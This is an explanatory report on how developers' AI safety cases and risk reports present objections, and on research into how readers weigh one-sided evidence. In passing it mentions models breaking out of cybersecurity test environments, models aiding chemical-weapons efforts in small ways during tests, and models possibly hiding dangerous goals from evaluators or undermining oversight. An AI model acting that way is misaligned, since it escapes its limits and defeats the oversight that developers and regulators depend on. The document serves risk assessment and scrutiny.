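# Counterarguments in frontier AI risk assessments: how to present them, and how readers weigh one-sided documents

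## What these documents are, and who reads them

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish documents in which they argue how dangerous those models are. The two main kinds are safety cases and risk reports, and they inform decisions such as whether to release a model or keep using it inside the company. The developer usually writes them and has the most to gain from a reassuring answer, so it matters how they handle counterarguments, or objections, which are reasons to doubt a document's conclusion or a step towards it. A one-sided document gives only the arguments for its conclusion.

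### Safety cases and risk reports

In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective (what "safe enough" means), the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The paper's sketch of an objective treats risk as unacceptable once the chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people reaches one in ten million per year. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show that it is safe enough.

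Safety cases are much older than modern AI. Industries such as energy and transport developed them after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. Most practitioners think safety cases work, though Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for this and that critics say safety cases give false assurance.

A risk report gathers the evidence for and against danger from a developer's models and estimates the risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report must cover the threat models (specific ways an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe), the test results, the safeguards, the risk that remains after them, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. A risk report is broader than a system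 card, which accompanies each new model. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed its activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally.

In principle, a safety case has to show that a system is safe, whereas a risk report has to give an honest estimate of the risk, which could be high. In practice, people use the names loosely. For example, a month after *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out, Bowman (2025) gave a talk about it titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. People still disagree about which form serves readers better.

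### A safety argument in miniature

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model could not, on its own, break into a power company's control system and shut it down. The argument might go like this:

1. Experts worked out how such an attack could proceed and built practice tasks easier than the real thing, so that a model which fails the tasks would also fail at the attack.
2. The model failed the tasks, even after the developer trained it on human demonstrations of how to do them.
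3. So the model cannot carry out the attack, and the developer can safely release it for the next six months.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument. A defeater is a counterargument aimed at one named claim, inference or piece of evidence in a safety case. One defeater for this argument challenges the move from step 2 to step 3. After release, users will connect the model to extra software ("scaffolding") that helps it plan, keep notes and try again, and with that help it might pass the tasks it failed in the laboratory. This worry is serious because testers, Clymer and colleagues think, will probably not find the best scaffolding for any given task.

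The defeater removes the reason for believing step 3, without challenging steps 1 and 2 or showing that the model is dangerous. The developer needs an answer to restore that reason, for instance that scaffolding improves too slowly to matter within six months, or that the developer will watch its progress and test again. If the answer is only partly convincing and the developer assesses, states and accepts the remaining risk, the objection becomes a residual doubt. A counter-case is a full argument, with its own evidence, that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Someone could build one here by writing the scaffolding and using it to get the model to complete the tasks.

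Real arguments are longer but have a similar structure. In the February report, Anthropic claimed that models trained in its usual way are unlikely to have dangerous goals of their own, that its tests found no sign of such goals in its model Claude Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Anthropic thought none of these three claims was sufficient alone. Finding no sign of dangerous goals is weak evidence if the model can hide them, so the third claim looks load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion would change if it failed. A strong objection to that claim deserves far more attention than an objection to some detail of the test results.

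### Authors and readers

The developer writes most of these documents about its own product, because hardly anyone else has the information. The pilot report took six months of analysis and drew on hundreds of people, according to the summary of Bowman's talk. At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft each risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. OpenAI also relied on its own staff. In a statement quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who has since resigned in protest, says he led the writing of the safety reports that came with each major launch.

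METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is one exception. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it about AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four companies took part.

Readers do not all get the same text, and company decision-makers see the most. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer use the report to decide what to deploy or develop next, and they also see the internal feedback. The board gets both, so its members may know of an objection that the report omits. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final version.

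Buhl and colleagues expect regulators to become readers too, using safety cases to check whether a developer has met its obligations. Elected officials already press for answers, though so far not always about risk reports. After Anthropic's models broke out of cybersecurity tests, the office of US Representative Casar asked the company whether anyone had noticed anomalous activity in the test environments before July 23. The company's reply did not address the question, so the office asked it again, which few readers have the standing to do.

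Outside reviewers see more than the public and less than the company, but how much they see varies a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and made no redactions. For another section of the same report, the reviewers also had extensive non-public data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

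Most other people see the parts of these documents that someone else has selected. Many learned of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report through stories like Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), which puts the company's view that the risk is low but not negligible below the alarming quotation. Some members of the public read the originals closely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi went through the August report and gave separate headings to individual training and monitoring failures that Anthropic had disclosed deep inside it.

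AI systems now do some of the selecting. Axios quoted Anthropic as writing that its models, in certain tests, knowingly supported "in small ways" efforts towards chemical weapons. The AI-generated summary at the top of NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* omits "in small ways" and describes the model as assisting in chemical weapon development. None of the summary's three points gives the overall risk rating.

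AI-generated summaries can also add claims. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, gives worries about misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason Anthropic will not release an internal model called Model 2. A much fuller account, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, mentions only that the company has no plans to release it. Even when an author weighs an objection and its answer carefully, many readers may see only a summary that leaves one of them out.

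### Three reasons why an objection is missing

These documents do include some objections. The limitations section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes the possibility that models are better at undermining oversight unnoticed than the company believes. An objection may be missing because nobody looked for it, because the author found it and left it out, or because the author redacted it. Anthropic's two 2026 reports contain an example of each.

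A risk report can omit an objection because the company never looked for it. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its February report while the filters were still missing from those platforms, and later acknowledged that it had not considered the platforms as a source of risk at all. Nothing in the account suggests that it knew of the problem and concealed it. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

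The example of an objection found and left out is a mild one, and it illustrates how a document can be one-sided even if every sentence in it is true. Before publishing its report in August, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or omitted anything. The review called the section largely faithful, and according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, it identified no statement that the authors seemed to know was false. But it described one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports", because the passage relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training that had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticism fair, said a fuller treatment would have been worthwhile with more time, and published the review along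 with the report.

The same review criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident, which it ranked among the most informative about how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It suggested that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic's policy lists four main grounds for redaction (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy), and the company promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

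Because of that undertaking, readers can see where a passage has been redacted, and can ask what it says or look for an outside reviewer who has read it. When an objection is missing, however, they often cannot tell from the public text alone whether nobody looked for it or the author found it and left it out. The first calls for a better search, while the second is a reason to doubt the author. Readers may not even notice that an objection is missing. Clymer and colleagues, following the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, warn that safety arguments often lack important considerations and that evaluators may miss the gaps.

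### Persuasion, credibility and accuracy

When people say that candour works or backfires, they can mean its effect on persuasion, credibility or accuracy. Persuasion is how far the document moves the reader towards its conclusion. Credibility is how much the reader trusts the author, and that trust carries over to the next document. Accuracy is how close the reader's own estimate ends up to what the full evidence supports.

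Here is the power-company argument again, with invented numbers. A reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model could carry out the attack. If the developer publishes only the three steps, her estimate falls to 2%. If the developer also includes the scaffolding objection and admits to having only a partial answer, her estimate falls to 6%, but she now thinks the developer is honest. If someone with all the evidence would say 7%, then the candid version persuades her less than the one-sided version but leaves her with a more accurate estimate and more trust in the developer.

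A document can also make its developer more credible while making the reader's estimate less accurate. Suppose that scaffolding makes almost no difference to this model, and that the full evidence supports 1%. The candid version still makes the developer look honest, but it leaves her estimate five points off, where the one-sided version would have left it one point off. So an experiment that measures only trust cannot show whether readers ended up better informed, and winning trust by airing objections does not show that a developer's estimate is right.

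One question is whether readers discount a document that omits strong objections or judge the evidence on the page as if it were complete. If they discount it heavily, a developer has a selfish reason to disclose objections. Otherwise, the developer benefits from omitting them, at least until somebody else finds them. The other question is whether stating an objection raises or lowers trust in the author and in the conclusion. Most of the experiments on either question come from outside AI, and it is far from obvious that a company board or a safety researcher reads the way the participants did.

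## Do readers discount what a document leaves out?

In experiments, many people judge the evidence in front of them as if it were complete, sometimes even when they know exactly how it was filtered. Researchers call this selection neglect. In theory, readers would instead notice when a safety case or risk report leaves out an objection and assume the worst, so the developer would gain very little by omitting it. Some circumstances make people warier, and outside reviewers and regulators are in them more often than people who read about a risk report in the news.

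### Why silence should be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the theory in 1981. They considered a seller who has information that buyers can check, and who wants buyers to think highly of the product. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) explains that if buyers know the seller has this information and this motive, the seller ends up disclosing everything, a result economists call unravelling.

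Suppose a developer tests a model's safeguards and gets a score from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), with each score equally likely. The developer can publish the score or withhold it, but cannot lie, and it wants readers to think the safeguards are as good as possible. Readers who see no score estimate it as the average of the scores a developer would withhold.

1. Suppose that at first no developer publishes, whatever its score. Readers learn nothing from silence and estimate 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing, so it publishes.
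2. Silence now means a 1, a 2 or a 3, and readers lower their estimate to 2. A developer with a 3 would do better by publishing.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, and the estimate falls to 1.5. A developer with a 2 publishes.
4. Only a developer with a 1 is still quiet. Readers who see no score estimate 1, which is correct, so the developer gains nothing by hiding it.

The same reasoning applies to objections. In the power-company example, one objection is that scaffolding (extra software) might help the model pass tests it failed in the laboratory. A developer with a convincing answer would include it in the safety case. If the developer never mentions scaffolding there, readers should suspect that its answer is poor.

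This depends on four assumptions: publishing costs nothing, whatever the developer publishes is true, readers know that the developer has a score, and readers think through what a developer would do with each possible score. If any of them fails, bad scores can stay hidden.

Suppose publishing has a downside for the developer equivalent to losing 0.75 points. A developer with a 2 would end up with 1.25 by publishing and 1.5 by keeping quiet, so it would keep quiet, and unravelling would stop one step early. Risk reports do have downsides like this. For example, a detailed account of how a safeguard fails could help someone get around it.

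Truthfulness is probably the safest of these assumptions. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, discuss the drug industry, where companies falsify results outright less often than they hide or delay them, and falsification usually brings harsher penalties. Merck, for example, delayed releasing data from trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. A company can withhold its worst results even when everything it publishes is true.

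Reasoning strategically about why a score is missing is hard for readers. A reader who infers nothing from a missing score estimates 3 every time, no matter how long developers have been publishing only their good scores. If a developer with a score of 1 doesn't publish it, the developer benefits because her estimate is two points too high.

### When the author may have nothing to disclose

Readers of a risk report often do not know whether the developer has the evidence they would like to see. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the unravelling argument fails under such uncertainty, because authors with bad evidence can keep quiet and readers cannot tell them from authors who have none.

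In the example, suppose there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test. If it did not, nobody knows how good the safeguards are, and the best estimate is the average, 3. Silence now comes from developers that never ran the test (50% of the total) and from developers that got a 1 or a 2 (10% each). Readers who see no score should therefore estimate:

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.6

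Readers put a silent developer's safeguards at 2.6, so a developer with a 2 prefers silence to publishing, while a developer with a 3 still publishes. Unravelling therefore stops with the two lowest of the five scores hidden, even though every reader reasons perfectly. Readers also give the 2.6 estimate to developers that never ran the test, whose average is 3, because developers with low scores are silent too.

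If readers are 90% sure that the test took place, only a developer with a 1 stays quiet, and the estimate after silence falls to about 1.7. Silence becomes more damaging as readers become surer that there is something to disclose. (How far a reader should mark down a real document is a question for "How to weigh a one-sided document".)

Anthropic was in this position in February 2026, when it left the missing biological-weapons filters out of its risk report because it had never looked for such a gap. Readers who assumed the company was hiding something would have had good reason to worry, even though it was not concealing anything. The simple model also understates the problem here, because it treats a developer that never ran the test as average, even though a company that has not looked for a weakness has had no chance to fix it.

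Most risk reports rest on many tests, and a developer can leave out some of the results. Gao models this case. For example, if an AI model passes 600 of 1,000 tests, its developer could publish all 600 passes and only 67 of the 400 failures. Readers would then see a 90% pass rate on 667 tests, which is the result they would see if a safer model with a true pass rate of 90% had taken a smaller set of tests. Gao points out that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete.

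In Gao's model, readers know about this trick and are sceptical of everyone who might be using it. Developers with good models and little data lose because readers doubt them even though they disclose everything, while developers with bad models and a lot of data gain. The trick works less well the more precisely readers know how much data the developer started with, and it stops working if they know the exact amount. In the example, a reader who knows that the developer ran 1,000 tests can ask about the missing 333.

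Developers can also keep testing after they have published a result. Dai and colleagues study an author who publicly commits to one experiment and reports the outcome, but can then run more experiments privately and publish only the favourable ones. In an AI version of their numerical example, a regulator blocks a model if the chance that it is safe is below one in three, allows a limited release if it is between one in three and two in three, and allows a full release above that.

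If the announced test leaves the chance that the model is safe at one in two, the developer has a reason to run a decisive test in secret. It can publish the result and get a full release if the model proves safe, or say nothing and keep the limited release if it doesn't. But if the announced test leaves the chance at three in four, the developer already gets a full release and cannot gain from a secret test. So readers have most reason to suspect hidden results when the published evidence is good enough for some purposes but could still be better.

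This suspicion hurts the author only when readers are unsure how many more experiments it could run. If everybody knows the limit is three, the author can run three trivial experiments and publish them all to prove it has hidden nothing. AI developers cannot easily do this, because they can rerun many tests cheaply and few people outside the company know how often they do.

### What people actually do

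These models assume that readers reason carefully about what is left out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a game much like the five-level example. One player privately learned a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent. The other player then guessed the number and earned more the more accurate the guess was, while the informed player earned more the higher the guess was.

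Informed players disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many guessers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. How much the informed players withheld was closely related to how they expected guessers to respond, and on average those expectations were right. This suggests that people hide bad news partly because they correctly expect others not to be sceptical enough, which matters for a developer deciding what to publish.

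Guessers in this game knew that the other player had a number, but readers of an ordinary text may not realise that anything is missing. Hunter Gehlbach, Carly Robinson and Angus Fletcher tested this in *The Illusion of Information Adequacy* (2024) with 1,261 Americans. Participants read about a school that was running short of water and decided whether it should merge with another school. A control group read arguments for and against the merger, a second group read only the arguments for it, and a third read only those against.

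People who had read half of the arguments felt about as well informed as people who had read all of them. They mostly decided in line with the side they had read, and they expected most other people to agree with them. Nobody in the experiment had warned them that the article was incomplete, and they mostly did not notice the gap on their own.

Telling readers that a document is one-sided helps less than one might hope. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (1996), Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky asked people to predict how juries would decide legal disputes. In one case, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after a dispute about where he could talk to employees. All participants read the background, then some read one lawyer's arguments and others read both lawyers'.

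People who had read only one lawyer's arguments knew there was another side and could easily have worked out what its lawyer would say, but their predictions still leaned towards the side they had read. They were also more confident than people who had read both sides, and generally less accurate. Their position is closer to that of someone reading a risk report, who usually knows that the company wrote it about its own product.

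In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) ran an experiment in which the correct discount can be calculated, which is hard to do in a legal dispute. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that fitted their guess and left out most or all of those that did not. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

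In one round, for example, participants who had guessed "above 100" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two numbers were missing. Both had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and counting them as 70 gives the correct estimate of 110. A control group that saw the same four numbers plus two 70s answered 109.8 on average. The group that had to work out the missing numbers answered 119.4, almost halfway between the correct estimate and the naive 130.

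The pattern was similar across all eight rounds. The filtered group had 74 people and the control group had 38. Enke measures neglect on a scale from 0 (the reader corrects fully for the missing numbers) to 1 (the reader averages only the numbers on the screen). Filtering raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6 and reduced people's expected earnings from the task to €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

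Most people were at one of two extremes rather than near this average. Across the filtered group and two variants of it, 60% of people were best described as either correcting fully for the missing numbers or ignoring them altogether. Among those who answered reasonably consistently, the share was 87%. If readers of risk reports are similar, it is misleading to imagine a typical reader who applies half the proper discount. Some readers would then heavily discount a report that left out a strong objection, while others would not discount it at all.

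Most of the people who got it wrong could do the arithmetic. When Enke asked what the average of ten numbers would be if all were above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. In another version with 75 people, the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so there was no bias to correct. Participants only had to remember that the missing numbers would average 100. Many again averaged only the visible numbers. Enke concludes that much of the problem is that the missing evidence never comes to mind.

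The basic result has held up. Enke had found the same split in similar, earlier experiments with 15 draws instead of six, and a repeat of the main version with 75 new people gave an average neglect of 0.5. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from other investors' outcomes. The neglect was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This may be because investors who choose well leave a record with few failures, and newcomers take that record as typical of all projects.

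Readers of AI documents could make a similar mistake with a company's track record. The public knows only about the models the company decided to release, so readers may learn little from a history of safe releases about a model that only just qualified for release.

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, interpret the results of Jin and colleagues, along with a 2026 experiment by Farina and colleagues, as evidence that people are sceptical about what has been left out, but not sceptical enough. That seems right on average, and it means a developer can still gain by leaving something out.

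### What makes readers warier

The simplest remedy is to remind people to consider what they haven't been shown. Enke gave 72 people one extra line of instructions, telling them to pay attention also to the numbers the computer had not shown them. Average neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.3, and the median from 0.5 to 0.1, although a fair number of people remained as wrong as before. In Brenner and colleagues' study of legal disputes, asking people to judge the strength of the other side's case also reduced the bias. Both prompts worked without supplying new evidence, because people can often correct for a gap once they think about it.

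Evidence conflicts on whether feedback teaches people to discount what is left out. Jin and colleagues found that guessers were too trusting when they lacked repeated feedback, which suggests that experience can teach people to distrust silence. But Enke let 75 people practise on six tasks, told them the correct answers and what they would have earned, and saw no improvement. They got feedback only three times, after every two tasks, which may have been too little. Learning the right answer also doesn't show people why theirs was wrong.

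Readers of risk reports get far less feedback than that. They usually find out about an omission months later, if at all. They are unlikely to learn how much to discount the next report from one correction a year, such as Anthropic's correction of its February risk rating, and they learn almost nothing when a low-probability catastrophe does not happen.

People neglect missing information more when the task is complex, which is a concern for anyone who writes or reads long technical documents. Enke compared two versions of the task in which, for people who had guessed "above 100", every missing number was a 70. In the simple version all the high numbers were 130, while in the complex one they were numbers such as 104, 128 and 148. Correcting for the missing numbers was equally easy in both, but neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the complex version, even though people spent longer on it. Cutting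 the number of draws from six to two reduced neglect by about as much as simplifying the numbers did.

Enke's explanation is that people who are busy with the calculation have less attention left for what is missing. Nobody has shown that this happens with a hundred pages of test results and threat models, but the explanation is not limited to numerical tasks. A reader working hard to follow an argument about whether a model could hide its goals from its developers may never ask which tests the developer did not describe.

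An opposing source can supply what the author left out, so readers do not have to imagine it. How well this works depends on how the two sides are presented together. Cao and Sun model two opposing advocates and a reader who averages what she sees. In their example, one observation in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. If the reader sees equal numbers of each, she estimates 6.5.

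Now suppose each advocate has a fixed set of observations and must leave a slot empty for each one it withholds. Because 9s are rare, the advocate who wants a high estimate can fill only a fifth of its slots, while the other can fill four fifths. The reader sees four 4s for every 9 and gets the right answer, 5, without correcting for anything. If advocates can fill the empty slots with more observations that support their side, the estimate goes back to 6.5.

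A news story with one reassuring quotation from the company and one alarming quotation from a critic resembles the version with equal numbers. Readers hear from both sides but still cannot tell whether the alarming finding came from one test in five or one in five hundred. Whether the opposing source provides evidence also matters. In Enke's earlier experiments, people who learned that two other participants had given different answers mostly stuck to their own. Everyone had received the same filtered numbers, so they could learn nothing from the disagreement about what was missing.

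Expertise is the condition with the least evidence. Enke's participants neglected the missing numbers less if they had better school grades or took longer to answer, but the effect of time was small. Taken at face value, the figures imply that a person who ignored the missing numbers would need about four extra minutes per task to start accounting for them, whereas the average time was 48 seconds. None of these experiments compared experts with novices in a technical field.

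A better reason to expect experts to discount more is that someone who has run tests for dangerous capabilities knows which ones a competent developer would run, and roughly how many. In terms of Dye's model, she is closer to 90% sure that the evidence exists, so she can infer something from its absence. A layperson who has never heard of scaffolding cannot notice that a safety case omits it.

### Regulators, outside reviewers and everyone else

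No published experiment appears to have tested how readers of AI safety cases or risk reports respond to missing objections. The studies above used numbers, juries, schools and investments, and most of the participants had no special knowledge of the subject. Applying their results to regulators or safety researchers involves a good deal of guesswork.

Enke expects that correcting for selection is much harder outside the laboratory. Enke's participants knew how many numbers were missing and could work out what they were likely to be, whereas nobody has a list of all the objections to a safety case. But a reader at a regulator has days instead of seconds, can consult colleagues and knows that a company with money at stake chose what to include. It is unclear whether these advantages outweigh the lack of such a list.

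Outside reviewers probably discount for omissions most accurately. They tend to know the field, and their job is to look for gaps, so they don't need a reminder like Enke's. How much they can check still depends on their access. Reviewers with non-public data, like those of Anthropic's section on automated research, can check some of what the company left out. Those who see only the internal version of a report, as Jurkovic and colleagues did, can read the redacted passages but, like any other reader, can't see evidence that was never included in the report.

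A regulator that can find out which tests took place can treat a missing result as withheld, and the unravelling argument then starts to apply. It also reads documents from several companies, so it may notice when one omits something the others discuss. Noticing an omission achieves less without the power to demand answers. Representative Casar's office, for example, could only repeat the question that Anthropic had not answered.

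Even a legal duty to disclose may leave gaps. Dai and colleagues describe how drug companies must report the results of all their trials. The companies register some trials in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes a missing result easy to spot. They do not register the trials they run after approval, and those are the ones whose findings they have sometimes concealed or delayed. Similarly, a regulator could know about the tests an AI developer runs before releasing a model but not about the tests the developer runs afterwards.

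Lay readers have almost none of these advantages. They rarely know which tests exist, and they often read a summary, where somebody has filtered the content a second time. The original's marked redactions and limitations section could remind them that something is missing, but a summary can easily leave both out. Lay readers can still turn to critics, journalists and bloggers, some of whom read the original closely.

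Readers may also distrust AI companies in general, which is different from discounting a particular omission. A reader who distrusts everything a developer publishes will discount a candid report as much as a one-sided one, and so gives the developer no reason to be candid.

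## Does stating counterarguments raise or lower trust?

A developer that includes a strong objection in a risk report may seem more honest, less sure of its conclusion, or both. In most experiments, including counterarguments leaves trust in the author unchanged or raises it slightly, and the gain is largest among readers who already doubted the conclusion. Belief in the conclusion depends partly on whether the author answers the objection. These effects are small, and most of the experiments used short texts about subjects other than AI.

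### Answered and unanswered objections

Communication researchers have long compared one-sided messages with two-sided messages, which also give opposing arguments. A two-sided message is refutational if it answers the opposing arguments and non-refutational if it only mentions them. In the power-company example, a developer would be writing a refutational message if they said that scaffolding could help the model pass the tests and then explained why this is unlikely within six months. If they only said that scaffolding could help, the message would be non-refutational.

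In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of how persuasive these messages are. He gives the main figures in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Across 42 studies, refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, non-refutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of −0.05. An earlier meta-analysis had ranked the three kinds of message in the same order. O'Keefe's explanation for the negative correlation is that an author who raises an objection without answering it gives readers a reason to disagree.

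Both effects are small. If half of all readers end up agreeing with the author, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54% of those who read the answered objection agree, compared with 46% of those who read the one-sided text. When the objection is left unanswered, about 47% agree, compared with 53% of those who read the one-sided text.

They also vary a lot from one study to the next. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the same 107 studies, which had 20,111 participants. With refutational and non-refutational messages lumped together, the average effect was almost exactly zero, because the small gain and the small loss cancelled out. O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. They did this for 30 choices that the author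 of a persuasive text might face, including these four:

| Choice | Studies | Average correlation with persuasion | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided instead of one-sided | 107 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Strong threat instead of weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Strong arguments instead of weak ones | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More evidence instead of less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

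In the next experiment, then, the two-sided text could win over 64% of readers and the one-sided text 36%, or the other way round. Knowing more about the message or the audience rarely helps predict which text will do better. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 93 averages for narrower conditions, such as one type of message or audience, and in 90 of them the likely range still included both gains and losses in persuasiveness. Answering objections makes a text more persuasive on average, but it could make a particular developer's text less persuasive.

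Only two of the 30 choices had an entirely positive range. One was a sales trick in which the seller confuses the customer with an odd phrase just before the pitch, and the other was giving more evidence. So a developer that wants readers to believe its conclusion would probably gain more from running more tests than from choosing between a one-sided and a two-sided format. Unfortunately, the same result suggests that a developer could also gain by running many tests and publishing mainly the passes.

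These figures all concern persuasion. On credibility, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes a robust body of research in which people find two-sided messages more trustworthy than one-sided ones, other things being equal. Advertising researchers have reached a similar view of advertisements that admit a weakness, and often cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend. O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded Eisend's work from their review because it counted several results from the same participants separately, which can make the evidence look more extensive than it is.

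Advertising is also a poor guide here because advertisers usually praise the features buyers care about most and admit to faults in less important ones. A phone maker might concede that its phone comes in only two colours. The scaffolding objection is more like conceding that the battery may catch fire, and buyers would probably react differently to that.

### Balanced messages about vaccines and nuclear power

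Kerr and colleagues ran two experiments on public risks, a topic closer to that of a risk report. They took official texts written to persuade and edited them to inform instead. The edited versions gave risks as well as benefits, stated how uncertain and how good the evidence was, and corrected common misunderstandings. These changes answered some objections and conceded others.

The first experiment took place in April 2021, with 2,928 UK adults under 50 who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One group of 977 read a text adapted from the website of the National Health Service, which encouraged vaccination and described the vaccines as safe and effective. A second group of 982 read the balanced version. It presented vaccination as the reader's own choice, gave results from a clinical trial and the frequency of common side effects, and acknowledged that nobody knew how long protection would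 last. It also explained that the vaccines do not alter DNA. (The remaining participants read a lightly edited version of the persuasive text.)

Participants rated how trustworthy the information was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their ratings of the people who had produced the text were also similar for the two versions. Those who read the balanced text were about as willing to get vaccinated as those who read the persuasive one.

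In the second experiment, 1,034 UK adults read about plans for a new nuclear power plant in either a persuasive text based on government policy documents or a balanced version. This time, readers of the balanced version gave higher trust ratings to both the information (4.92 against 4.70) and its producers (4.63 against 4.35). Readers of the persuasive version were nevertheless more in favour of building the plant.

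Kerr and colleagues did not measure support for the plant before people read the texts, so they cannot tell whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced one lowered it. This hardly matters to a developer that needs approval for one release, because the persuasive text does better either way. A developer that expects to publish another report in a few months has more reason to care about the trust it would lose by being one-sided.

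The effect of balance on trust depended heavily on what people already believed. In the nuclear experiment, Kerr and colleagues' regression implies that someone whose view of nuclear power was one standard deviation more negative than average would rate the balanced text nearly half a standard deviation more trustworthy than the other text. Someone whose view was one standard deviation more positive than average would see practically no difference. The vaccine experiment had the same pattern with smaller effects. Most of its participants already thought the vaccines were safe and effective, which probably explains why the two texts scored about the same overall.

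Sceptical readers also reported arguing less in their heads with the balanced version, probably because people who know about a side effect will think of it even if the text leaves it out. Similarly, an AI safety researcher may keep thinking about scaffolding while reading a safety case that never mentions it.

At the other extreme, the 14% of participants most in favour of vaccines found the persuasive version slightly more trustworthy. If the same holds for risk reports, critics of a developer would give it more credit for stating objections than its supporters would. That could mislead a company that tests drafts on its own staff.

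In experiments with American and Danish participants, published in 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that openness about a COVID-19 vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Kerr and colleagues saw no such loss of willingness. The difference may depend on what the bad news is, since a balanced text about a vaccine with rare and mostly mild side effects also contains a lot of good news.

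*Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* describes different reasons why people call for openness about vaccines. Some hope it will change beliefs about vaccines, others want to secure trust in science, and others see it as an ethical duty. Petersen's result would disappoint the first group and please the second, while the third would want openness whatever the result.

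### Ranges and vague admissions

Stating a counterargument often means admitting uncertainty, and the wording of the admission seems to affect trust. In most of the earlier studies reviewed by Kerr and colleagues, giving a numerical range around an estimate did not reduce trust. In some studies, however, people trusted the source less when the range was very wide or when the author said only that there was "some uncertainty". The review cites a 2020 study by van der Bles and colleagues on both points.

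If this carries over, a developer risks its credibility less by writing "we think there is a 2 to 6% chance that better scaffolding would let the model pass these tests" than by writing "some uncertainty remains about scaffolding". The range is also more useful to readers, who can compare it with their own estimates. But the developer needs some basis for the numbers, because inventing a range to sound candid would be worse than writing the vague sentence.

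Admitting that the evidence is weak has had mixed effects. People trusted claims less when a label described the underlying research as low quality than when the label said high quality or there was no label. But when scientists disclosed the limitations of their evidence in news or online reports, their credibility rose or stayed the same. This may be because readers who see only a low-quality label know they should doubt the claim but not what the problem is, which they can learn from a stated limitation.

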